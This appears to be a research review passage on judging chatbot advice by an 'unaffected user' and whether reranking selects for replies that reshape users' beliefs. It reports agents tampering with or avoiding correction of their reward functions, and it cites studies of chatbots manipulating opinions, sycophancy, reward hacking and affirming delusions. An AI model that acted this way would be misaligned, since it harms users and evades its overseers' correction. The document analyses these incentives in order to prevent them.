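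One example in the 2020 paper is a website that chooses posts to attract clicks. Changing users' opinions can earn more clicks, so the paper proposes scoring posts by what the user would have clicked on if their opinions hadn't changed. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a case where this helps. The site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. They have a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post, but reading it makes them so keen on pandas that they click all the rest. Five panda posts earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts earn about 0.97. If the calculation holds the user's opinion of pandas fixed, the panda posts earn only about 0.66, so the site shows cats.

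### Three possible judges

An unaffected judge could be any of three people:

1. **The user before the reply.** This is the furious person who typed the message and has not yet heard that the sister was always hostile.
2. **The user without the AI.** This is the same person a week later, if they had never opened the chatbot. They may have calmed down or talked to a friend.
3. **The informed user.** This person has time to think and accurate information about the sister and the consequences, but never reads the reply's persuasive wording.

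All three judges would probably agree about a television that lacks 8K. They may disagree about reply B, because the first judge is still angry and might resent being told to wait, while the other two might be grateful. The third judge is closest to reflective endorsement but also the most hypothetical.

### Scoring the future by present standards

The formal work on the first judge began with wireheading by agents whose evaluator is software. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write R(Sₜ; Θₜ) for the reward in state Sₜ under the reward function Θₜ in force at the time. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of these rewards, so it can gain by changing Θ. Their first remedy, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is the familiar one of judging plans by the present evaluator. An agent deciding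 at time k maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

They illustrate this with a small grid world in which the agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. An agent that scores the future by its present function leaves the tiles alone. If it considers that a corrected function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect, it has no reason to avoid correction and ends up collecting diamonds.

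For a chatbot, the user's standards correspond to Θ. If the scorer simulated a month of conversations in which the user's changing standards determined the later replies, the first judge would give a high score to a reply that stops the user from changing their mind. A reranker that ignores its own later replies avoids this problem.

The proof also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. That is plausible for a file on a computer, but people's standards affect the world because people act on them.

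### Learning standards without steering them

The second judge can change over time, so a system has to predict what that person would come to want. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, examine when an agent can learn its goal without also steering what it learns. They compare three instructions about a goal written on paper in an envelope:

- Pursue the goal that someone put in the envelope an hour ago. The agent can't affect this goal.
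- Pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour. The agent can write an easy one itself.
- Pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but the note gives it no information about the goal it is supposed to pursue.

The third instruction describes the second judge. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. They call it *unriggable*, a weaker property, if the agent can't shift the goal on average.

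The weaker property, unriggability, isn't enough. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets its reward when the other side wins. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, a company that checked only whether its chatbot had changed users' average approval could miss that it had reversed many individuals' opinions.

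In the experiments, the agent plays a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10, becoming a doctor earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. A standard agent adopts the goal given by the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent adopts the goal the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her, and the researchers treat that goal as correct.

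| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother first, though it can already predict her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks neither and goes for the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the agent avoids a question because it would not like the answer. A chatbot scored by a user's eventual verdict could have a similar reason not to ask whether the sister ever apologised.

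The drawback of the counterfactual method is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with an uninfluenceable goal still has an incentive to gather information about that goal, and might interrogate the user to get it.

### Ignoring effects that run through the user's mind

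Before MONA, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a more general method. They call some parts of the world *delicate*, such as a person's political beliefs, because it is hard to specify what they should be like and easy to cause harm by deliberately changing them. The method removes any gain from changing these beliefs, rather than rewarding the right ones. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had formalised a simpler version of the idea, which she credits to Chris Olah.

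If a is the action under consideration and ā is a harmless default action, the score is

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have been after the default. The score counts the effects of a, except those that pass through Z.

Their first example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. If the calculation assumes the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, pushing earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. This removes a motive for harm but doesn't make the agent care about the person, so if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way.

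Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z_ā. A developer can simulate a trustworthy default policy, use a rule for how the state normally changes, or keep the state as it is now. Keeping the current state gives the first judge, and the other two methods can give the second. None directly gives the informed user, but a developer could approximate that judge by making the default action an accurate briefing.

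The formal methods cut different links:

| Method | Link it cuts | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Present reward function (Everitt and colleagues) | From the user's changed standards to the verdict | Anything the reply leads the user to do |
| Counterfactual learning (Armstrong and colleagues) | From the system's actions to the standards used for the verdict | Anything the reply leads the user to do |
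| Path-specific objective (Farquhar and colleagues) | From the reply to the protected part of the user's mind | Only effects that don't pass through that part |

The path-specific cut is the strictest, but a chatbot can't apply it to the reader's whole mind. A reply affects the world almost entirely through its reader, so if the calculation held all the reader's thoughts fixed, there would be almost no consequences to score.

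A developer would therefore have to choose what to protect. If only the user's belief about the sister's character is protected, reply C is scored as though the user ignored its story but kept the draft, sent it and regretted it, so C scores about the same as A. If the user's anger is also protected, reply B gets no credit for letting it subside. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision.

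The looser cuts are easier to apply to advice. Under them, the user acts on whatever the reply made them believe, and then someone the reply didn't affect judges what happened. Reply C gets its 2 this way. But there is still an incentive to change the user's mind whenever doing so leads to something the judge likes.

### Influence that the judge would welcome

Derek, the reluctant poet, shows how this can go wrong. His original self wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, so if that self is the judge, the assistant should keep him in a life he rates at −10 a step. Carroll and colleagues conclude that judging by a person's initial wishes can make their later experience arbitrarily bad. The second judge doesn't help, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

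In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This fully satisfies his original self, whose score rises from −1 to 0, but his new self, who is anxious and still short of his target, scores the same situation at −5.

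These cases need different remedies. The anxiety is a means of making the man drink more, so a path-specific objective that held his target fixed would remove the reward for frightening him. Derek's misery is a side effect of a life that his earlier self wanted, so removing the incentive to change his standards wouldn't prevent it. A fully informed judge might prevent it, because they would know how unhappy Derek was going to be, but even that isn't certain, since the original Derek already accepts unhappiness for the sake of poetry.

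Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, because of side effects, their method is safe only if the protected state is *stable*, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They tested it in the simulated news feed built by Krueger and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Protecting users' preferences slowed the drift in their interests but did not stop it. There was no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because any exposure changes users in this simulation.

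The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable because many sources already influence people. This reasoning seems less reassuring for someone who discusses their family with a single chatbot every night.

### A judge who is out of date

A fixed judge can also preserve views that the user would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which people come to enjoy whatever they do. A human player at first enjoys only delivering plates. A robot partner that serves this original taste has a reason to block the player from putting an onion in a pot, because the player might start to like it.

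One option is to update the judge regularly, for example by using the user as they are at the start of each conversation. This may not help someone whose views the system has already entrenched, because they will express the same views again. It also lets influence build up. If each conversation shifts the user slightly, the shifted user counts as the unaffected judge in the next one, and no single reply appears to cause a large change.

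The other option is to use the second judge, who can grow up, calm down or learn from friends. But people also change for no clear reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), people made hypothetical choices about who should receive a kidney. Their preferences shifted within days, and the choices alone didn't show why. Whoever builds a scorer to predict how someone would have developed without the AI therefore has to separate real changes of mind from random variation, or decide that the difference doesn't matter.

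### Too little credit for teaching

Suppose a reply teaches someone to notice when a graph is misleading. The user as they were before the reply can't see the problem and may consider the new caution a nuisance. The user as they would have developed without the AI may never learn to see it. Carroll and colleagues object to judging by natural development for this reason, since it forgoes improvements in people beyond what would have happened anyway.

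The informed judge works best when the improvement consists of learning facts. If the user misread their sister's last message and a reply points out that it was an apology, a judge who knows this will approve of the reply. A skill or a new taste is harder to convey in a briefing. Reading a list of facts about jazz wouldn't train the judge's ear the way a year of good lessons would.

For some products the loss may be acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that safeguards should become stricter as a system's influence grows. On that view, a shopping assistant might not need an unaffected judge, while a companion that remembers its user for years probably would. The paper itself proposes several constraints on how preferences may change, rather than one fixed judge. These include reflective endorsement, limits on influence and protection for the person's ability to form accurate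 beliefs. It also accepts that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements, a choice the unaffected judge was supposed to avoid.

### A verdict that nobody gives

A company can soon check a scorer's prediction that a user will put a heart on a reply, but it can never check what the unaffected user would have said about the reply's consequences, because the person who lives through them has read the reply.

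Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. Simulations can calculate them, but only as accurately as they model people. Everitt and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactual standards. If the same stable causes shape a person's standards with and without the system's influence, the system can learn those causes from what it observes and use them to infer what the standards would have been without its influence.

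The data for this are scarce. The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out that earlier posts may already have changed the opinions of the people whose clicks were logged. A developer could use only the first post each person saw, but would have to discard most of the data. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to use only each user's first conversation.

A randomised test could check part of the prediction. A company could show some users the default reply and others the persuasive one, then later ask both groups what they believe about the subject. This would show how beliefs develop on average after the default reply, but not what a particular user who saw the persuasive reply would otherwise have thought. The company would have to measure beliefs as well as decisions. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that AI answers can strengthen or weaken a person's belief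 without changing their final decision.

The first judge is the easiest to check because a chatbot could ask the user, before helping, how they would feel if they sent the message and the sister stopped calling. The answer would come from a real person whom the reply had not yet affected, but that person would be angry and guessing about the future.

### What the simulated judge may read

If the judge is a language model, keeping the reply from affecting it means controlling what goes into its prompt. For each candidate reply, the judge could receive what the user wrote before the reply, a prediction of what the user would do and what would follow, and relevant facts from a source other than the reply. It should not receive the reply or the simulated user's thoughts after reading it. The prediction of what would follow should come from a world model that isn't given the reply either.

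Persuasion could still reach the judge through the summary of events. In "The user finally saw how hostile the sister was and cut contact", the word "saw" implies that reply C's story is true. "The user cut contact after the chatbot made an unsupported claim about her childhood" describes the same event without endorsing the story. Models used as judges are sensitive to wording. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions to math problems, and all 14 models tested often gave them inflated scores. Special prompts only partly fixed this.

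The chatbot can also influence the judge through the user's history. By the twentieth message of a conversation, the user may be repeating what the chatbot told them in the third. Deleting the chatbot's messages from the record wouldn't remove its ideas from the user's messages. A snapshot of the user from before the topic first arose would be safer, but it might miss real events since then.

Armstrong and Gorman use a mobile game to show a subtler way for influence to return. The game matches a new player against an expert who has an expensive sword. The player loses, overrates the sword and buys it. A developer could try to remove the incentive to cause this by predicting purchases from the player's original opinion of the sword, while still counting what they learned about the game. But if the player's knowledge of the game and opinion of the sword tend to change together, the influence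 can return through that knowledge. Similarly, a scorer might ignore the user's new belief about the sister but keep their new "understanding of the family", which includes the same story.

A developer can test for some of these leaks without observing the true verdict. They could take two replies with very different persuasive force, pair both with the same events and facts, and run the whole pipeline on each. If the judge's scores differ consistently, something about the replies is affecting them. Passing the test would show only that the replies' wording doesn't affect the judge, not that the judge resembles the user.

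No published system appears to rerank personal advice by an unaffected user's verdict. The nearest recent implementation, in *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), is instead meant to stop a language model from changing its answers under social pressure from the user, while still letting it respond to evidence. In the test, a user disagrees with the model, and the stated reliability of the user's source determines whether the disagreement counts as evidence or only as pressure. The method runs the model a second time on a version of the conversation without the pressure, and ties the model's answer to the result. With this method, the model resisted pressure and accepted evidence essentially every time.

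A simulated judge could use the same technique to respond to a reply's facts but not its flattery. However, Yang and Yeung present their result as an upper bound for cases where someone can construct the pressure-free version, not as a deployable solution. Their benchmark specifies how reliable each source is, but to remove the pressure from reply C, someone would first have to know that the story about the sister was false.

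## Whether choosing among replies favours those that shape reflection

No published system scores advice by how a user would judge it if the reply had not affected them. A reranker built today would therefore have to predict the real user's later judgement, which would include any effect the reply had on that user. One objection is that this effect shouldn't matter, because a reranker with fixed weights neither plans nor learns.

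But selection pressure requires neither, as the angry-message example showed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about flawed scorers.

### The score as a sum

The size of the effect is easier to see if the later verdict on a reply is split in two:

S = B + P

B is the unaffected judge's verdict, and P is what the reply adds to that verdict by changing the person who judges it. In the angry-message example, the persuasive reply C scores 8 because B is 2 and P is 6, while P is 0 for the other two replies. P can also be negative, as when clickbait leaves a reader disillusioned. A high P isn't always bad, since a user may rate a reply higher because of what it taught them.

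Suppose that B and P vary independently across the drafts for one message. Both are normally distributed with mean 0, and their standard deviations are 1 for B and 0.5 for P, so shaping varies half as much as quality. The variance of S is then 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and P contributes 0.25, or a fifth, of it. Because B and P are normal, a draft with score S therefore has an expected P of S/5.

With four drafts, the highest of four standard normal draws averages 1.03, so the winning draft's score averages 1.03 × √1.25 = 1.15. A fifth of that, 0.23, comes from shaping.

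| Drafts (N) | Winner's average P | Winner's average B | Average B if the scorer predicted only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 2.51 |

Shaping makes up a fifth of the gain at every N, because the split depends only on how much B and P vary. Generating more drafts raises both B and P in the chosen reply. These numbers are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to rank by later verdicts. The chosen replies are much better than a random draft even by the unaffected judge's standard, and the user loses only about a tenth of the improvement that a perfect scorer for B would give.

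The basic effect doesn't depend on normal distributions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that for any bounded property g of a reply, best-of-N changes the average of g by exactly

N × Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹)

where U is the share of the generator's drafts that score no higher than the reply in question. The change is positive when drafts with more of the property tend to rank near the top, and nothing in the formula requires planning or learning. For example, suppose that 10% of drafts change the user's mind, and that these are spread evenly over the top half of the scorer's ranking. If the system shows the best of four, about 19% of the replies that users see will change their minds.

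Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then ran best-of-N with an instruction-tuned model. Larger values of N produced more agreement with the user's mistake on those questions and less on the others.

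They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that scorers become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, because that person shares the mistake. If this is true, it counts against ranking replies by the user's later verdict, since the user is always the person who wrote the message.

### Correlation and rare, large effects

Shaping's share of the gain is no longer a fifth if B and P are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, meaning that persuasive replies also tend to be good ones, the share rises to 29%. With a correlation of −0.5 it falls to zero, and with a stronger negative correlation the reranker favours less persuasive replies.

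That reassurance depends on drafts varying less in shaping than in quality. If P has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, and its correlation with B is −0.8, the draft chosen from four has an average B of −0.46, which is worse for the user than a draft picked at random. Reply C fits this pattern because it combines bad advice with a story persuasive enough to make up for it. Nobody seems to have measured which pattern real advice follows.

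Rare but powerful replies are also a problem. Suppose that B varies as before, but P is 0 for 99% of drafts and 10 for the remaining 1%, which convert the reader completely. A converting draft is chosen whenever the generator produces one.

| Drafts (N) | Chance that the user sees a converting reply | Winner's average B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.51 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.09 |

Increasing the number of drafts from 4 to 16 helps the user on average, but increasing it from 16 to 100 makes the replies worse by the unaffected judge's standard.

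Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study selection for ever higher scores when a score is the sum of a true value and an independent error. They prove that, in the limit, the true value is no better than average if the error is heavy-tailed (extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's. If the error has sufficiently light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the true value keeps rising. The proofs hold for any independent added term, so they apply to P as well as to errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and still find an example in which a heavy-tailed discrepancy leads to overoptimisation.

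It is unclear whether the effect of replies on people is heavy-tailed. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model with a standard reward model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed, but they did not measure how much the replies changed readers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that feedback loops between a recommender system and its users might cause heavy tails. If so, the risk is probably greater for a companion chatbot used every night than for a shopping assistant.

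### Why a better predictor doesn't help

P is not prediction error. As with reply C, a perfect predictor of the later verdict gives it full credit.

Improving the predictor can even increase shaping. In the first example, B has a standard deviation of 1 and P has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scorer also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of four drafts has an average B of 0.84 and an average P of 0.21. Eliminating the error raises B to 0.92 and P to 0.23, so the user gets better replies that also influence them slightly more.

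Prediction error is a separate problem, and researchers understand it much better. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that, under standard assumptions, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or reverses once, in either direction, as N grows.

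Accuracy can fall steeply when best-of-N uses many drafts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-N on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, with up to 512 drafts per problem. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a harder reasoning benchmark, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

To fix this, they penalise unusual replies. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal features on typical replies. Its error is larger on unusual replies, so they subtract that error from the score. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. On the harder benchmark, the scorer did so badly that simply choosing the reply with the smallest penalty worked best, with 22.1% accuracy at N = 512.

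Another remedy, soft best-of-N, relies less on the top score by picking a draft at random, with better odds for higher-scoring drafts. Khalaf and colleagues found that it prevented the decline when they tuned the odds well, which requires some measurements of true quality. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. The better settings raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 8 or 9 percentage points from the unsteered model's 43.8%, but no single setting was best on every measure, and the paper describes the remedy as modest. Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking for rerankers judged by win rate.

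None of these methods reduces P specifically. If a developer tunes the odds using users' actual later verdicts, which the replies have already shaped, the tuning counts that shaping as true quality. Softer selection reduces P, but in the example with normal distributions it reduces B in the same proportion. A penalty on unusual replies would help only if the replies that shape people look unusual.

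### An experiment that reranked for persuasion

The best evidence that reranking can select for influence comes from research on political persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. Most participants talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effects below are differences from a control group that had no persuasive conversation, unless they compare two versions of a chatbot.

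In some conditions, a reranker chose each of the chatbot's messages from 12 drafts in the second experiment and 20 in the third. It picked the draft with the highest predicted effect on the participant's opinion. The predictions came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations. They trained it to predict the final change of opinion from the conversation up to each turn. To keep the model from overfitting, they also trained it to predict some immediate reactions, including whether the user would give the latest message a thumbs up.

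Conversations with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, moved opinions by 7.3 points without reranking. Reranking added 2.32 points, an increase of almost a third. It made Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The gain was much smaller with commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Reranking had no measurable effect on them in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. The pooled gain was 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8.

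With the open models, reranking also added an average of 1.15 factual claims per conversation and lowered the share of claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. The scorer probably gave higher scores to drafts with many claims, and those drafts happened to contain more errors. The errors themselves probably didn't persuade people, because when the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information, its accuracy fell by a similar amount but it was no more persuasive. Messages full of facts and figures are fairly ordinary for a chatbot, so a penalty on unusual replies might well miss them.

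The experiment shows that drafts of the same message differ in how much they change people's minds, and that a model can predict the difference well enough to select the more persuasive ones. But it is a poor guide to the size of P in ordinary advice, because its generators, unlike most chatbots, had instructions to persuade, and its scorer predicted the change of opinion directly. A scorer of later verdicts would favour such a change only when it made the user think better of the reply. On the other hand, all the drafts for a given message used the same persuasive strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues think a reranker would do better if it could also choose among strategies.

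When the researchers followed up with participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained. They measured this only for GPT-4o without reranking, so it isn't known whether the extra persuasion from reranking lasts as long.

Several follow-ups appeared in 2026, but they used prompting to make models persuasive, and there seems to be no replication of the reranking result. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of the newer models it tested and Grok 4 the least. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinions, with outcomes that included donating money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the human competitors included professional canvassers,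 and the most persuasive people received large cash incentives and time to prepare. These results make it more plausible that current models can write replies with a high P, but they don't show how much P varies among four drafts of the same reply.

A developer could also use a scorer like the one in the *Science* experiment to favour replies that change the user's opinions less. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. A developer could similarly subtract a penalty for each draft's predicted effect on the user's opinions, but this would penalise teaching as well as manipulation. Shapira and colleagues also warn that any detector of agreement will be noisy, and that optimising against it risks exploiting its errors.

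### What makes the pressure stronger

Fine-tuning the generator on the reranker's picks removes the main limit on selection. Suppose the reranker always picks the manipulative reply that turns up once in a million drafts. If the company repeatedly picks the best of four drafts and trains the generator to imitate the picks exactly, each round increases the reply's frequency at most fourfold. About one user in a thousand sees it after five rounds, and 65% do after ten.

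Real training copies the winners less faithfully. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned their open models on 9,270 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This raised the models' persuasiveness by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, and also made them more accurate. So a single round of imitation may pass on little of what made the winners persuasive. Repeated rounds can still matter, as they did for the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained.

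The effects of selection can also add up over a conversation. The persuasion experiment reranked every message, and the average conversation had seven turns. If each effect lasts and the effects add together, the numbers in the first table give a total expected shaping of 7 × 0.23, or about 1.6, for choosing from four drafts seven times. This is over three times the standard deviation among single drafts, yet a reviewer who reads each reply alone might find it harmless.

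The company can add another layer of selection without meaning to. If it tests several versions of the reranker on users and keeps the one with the best later ratings, it selects among rerankers as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments selected among learners. As a fix, they proposed repeatedly moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the simulated news feed.

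Something similar can happen to a chatbot's standing instructions. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic process rewrote a prompt to score better with an AI judge. The pass rate for the quality of the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, while precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Once such wording is in the prompt, it affects every draft, whereas a reranker would have to find it by chance in each conversation.

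The pressure would be strongest if the generator tailored its drafts to the scorer. The discussion so far assumes that it doesn't, so persuasive drafts are no more common than usual. A capable model could tailor all four drafts this way if it had information that the user's later approval would decide which one wins. Training might also produce this behaviour without that information. Khalaf and colleagues cite methods that train a generator for use with best-of-N selection, which rewards it for drafts that rank well.

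### When the drafts barely differ

The strongest argument that plain reranking is safe is that a reranker can only select on differences among its drafts, and four drafts from a well-behaved model may hardly differ in how much they shape the user. If the standard deviation of P is 0.1 instead of 0.5, shaping makes up only 1% of the gain, and the best of four drafts has an average P of 0.01. Likewise, in the formula from Shapira and colleagues, a property that doesn't vary among the drafts has zero covariance with anything, so no value of N can amplify it.

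The results with commercial models support this argument. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that reranking had little effect on those models because their developers' training had made their replies more consistent, which left the scorer less variation to choose from. Their scorer was built to find the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts per message. An ordinary assistant with four drafts and no instructions to persuade would probably give a reranker even less variation.

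But drafts can be similar because they are all persuasive. Before reranking, the commercial models moved opinions by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 for the open ones. When P varies little between drafts, the reranker adds little influence, but whichever draft it picks may still influence the user a lot.

The average can also hide effects on the users who matter most. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to treat 2% of its users badly while behaving properly with everyone else. If drafts differ in their influence only for a small group, such as people who are isolated or in crisis, P will barely vary across the whole user base, but the reranker will still select for it within that group. A company could check this by randomising which draft of a message users see, measuring how much their beliefs change, and reporting the results for vulnerable users separately.

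## Whether time and outcomes expose bad influence

A persuasive reply gains from a later verdict only if it still influences the user when they give that verdict. The influence might fade before then, or the user might see results that contradict the reply. If either reliably removed the influence, the shaping term P would shrink towards zero, and a reranker could safely use the user's real later verdict.

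Results can correct a user's verdict on a reply only if the user sees them and would interpret them the same way whatever the reply had led them to believe. Finding that a television lacks 8K meets both conditions. The sister's silence meets only the first, because a user who believes the persuasive reply C takes the silence as proof that she was always hostile.

### Results that users can check

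The case for waiting is strongest when a reply has a clear result that people can't foresee by reading it. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied replies of this kind in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. The study had 126 participants and a pool of 300 maths and trivia questions, each with two AI-written step-by-step plans. Users first picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. The system then gave them one of the two at random. From 4,388 attempts, the researchers worked out which plan in each pair had helped more, using a statistical model that separates the quality of a plan from the skill of its users.

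The plan most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% by chance. Users also didn't know which plan suited them personally, since they did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. Six reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, were also close to chance at picking the more helpful plan. Some of the errors would have been hard to foresee. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton, users preferred a plan to look up his "biggest box office hit" over one to look up his major films. But when five of them searched for that phrase, the search engine returned an irrelevant page. Accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other.

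These results show that users' foresight was poor, but not whether their hindsight would have been good, because users did not rate the plans again after trying them. Each person also used only one plan per question, since they would have known the answer by the second attempt, so someone who struggled couldn't tell whether the other plan would have been easier. The researchers could tell by pooling results from many users. Where success is measurable, a company may do better to measure it across users than to ask each one how the advice turned out.

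Users do seem to take a clear result into account once they learn it. In Liang and colleagues' human study, shoppers who learned the result rated the dishonest chatbot lower. But personal advice rarely produces a result as clear as a wrong answer or a missing feature.

### Regret and continued belief

The largest study of how personal advice from a chatbot can go wrong is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chatbot site of the AI company Anthropic. A small Claude model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then graded the rest, from none to severe, for three risks:

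- The user could come to believe something false.
- The user could adopt the chatbot's moral judgements in place of their own.
- The user could take actions, scripted or chosen by the chatbot, that don't fit their values.

Over 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

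The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of users adopting false beliefs in 0.048%, or about 270 and 720 conversations in a sample of this size. They found no cases of distorted moral judgement, but warn that their method could easily miss them.

In the cases of distorted action, users had typically sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them to write. They often voiced regret, some immediately, and said the message hadn't sounded like them. In the cases of false belief, users had become convinced of things like coordinated surveillance, a vast fraud or a love interest's hidden feelings. Most of these users still held their beliefs, and some had ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble.

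People in both groups suffered bad results, but only one group commonly blamed the advice. This is consistent with users revising their judgement of advice after bad results only when their beliefs allow it. Users who regretted a message could still recognise that it wasn't something they would have written, while users who believed in a plot could interpret almost anything as part of it. In one large cluster of severe cases, they treated technical glitches and coincidences as further evidence that someone was targeting them, and the chatbot agreed.

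The contrast in regret is weaker than it looks, however, because part of it comes from how the researchers defined the two groups. They counted expressions of regret among the signs of a distorted action, so they would often have missed a user who sent a drafted message and stayed happy with it. They identified false beliefs by other signs, such as statements of conviction and actions based on the belief. The words "frequently" and "most" also come from model-written summaries of about 50 cases each, and the paper gives no exact proportions.

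The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation. A user who realized a month later that the belief was false wouldn't appear in the data, nor would one who regretted a message but never came back to say so. Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably lower bounds for this reason. The study establishes that some people go on believing even after losing money or a relationship because of the belief, but not how common they are or how many eventually change their minds.

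### What users and scorers approved of

Sharma and colleagues then examined 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated, 79.8% of them with a thumbs up. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than this average. The share was well below average in conversations with signs of a distorted action, but above average in those where the user had adopted a false belief.

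In its summary of the research, Anthropic says a core part of the challenge is the gap between how users see these conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards. A hindsight rating is meant to close that gap, but the users with false beliefs had no such gap, because they approved both before and after acting.

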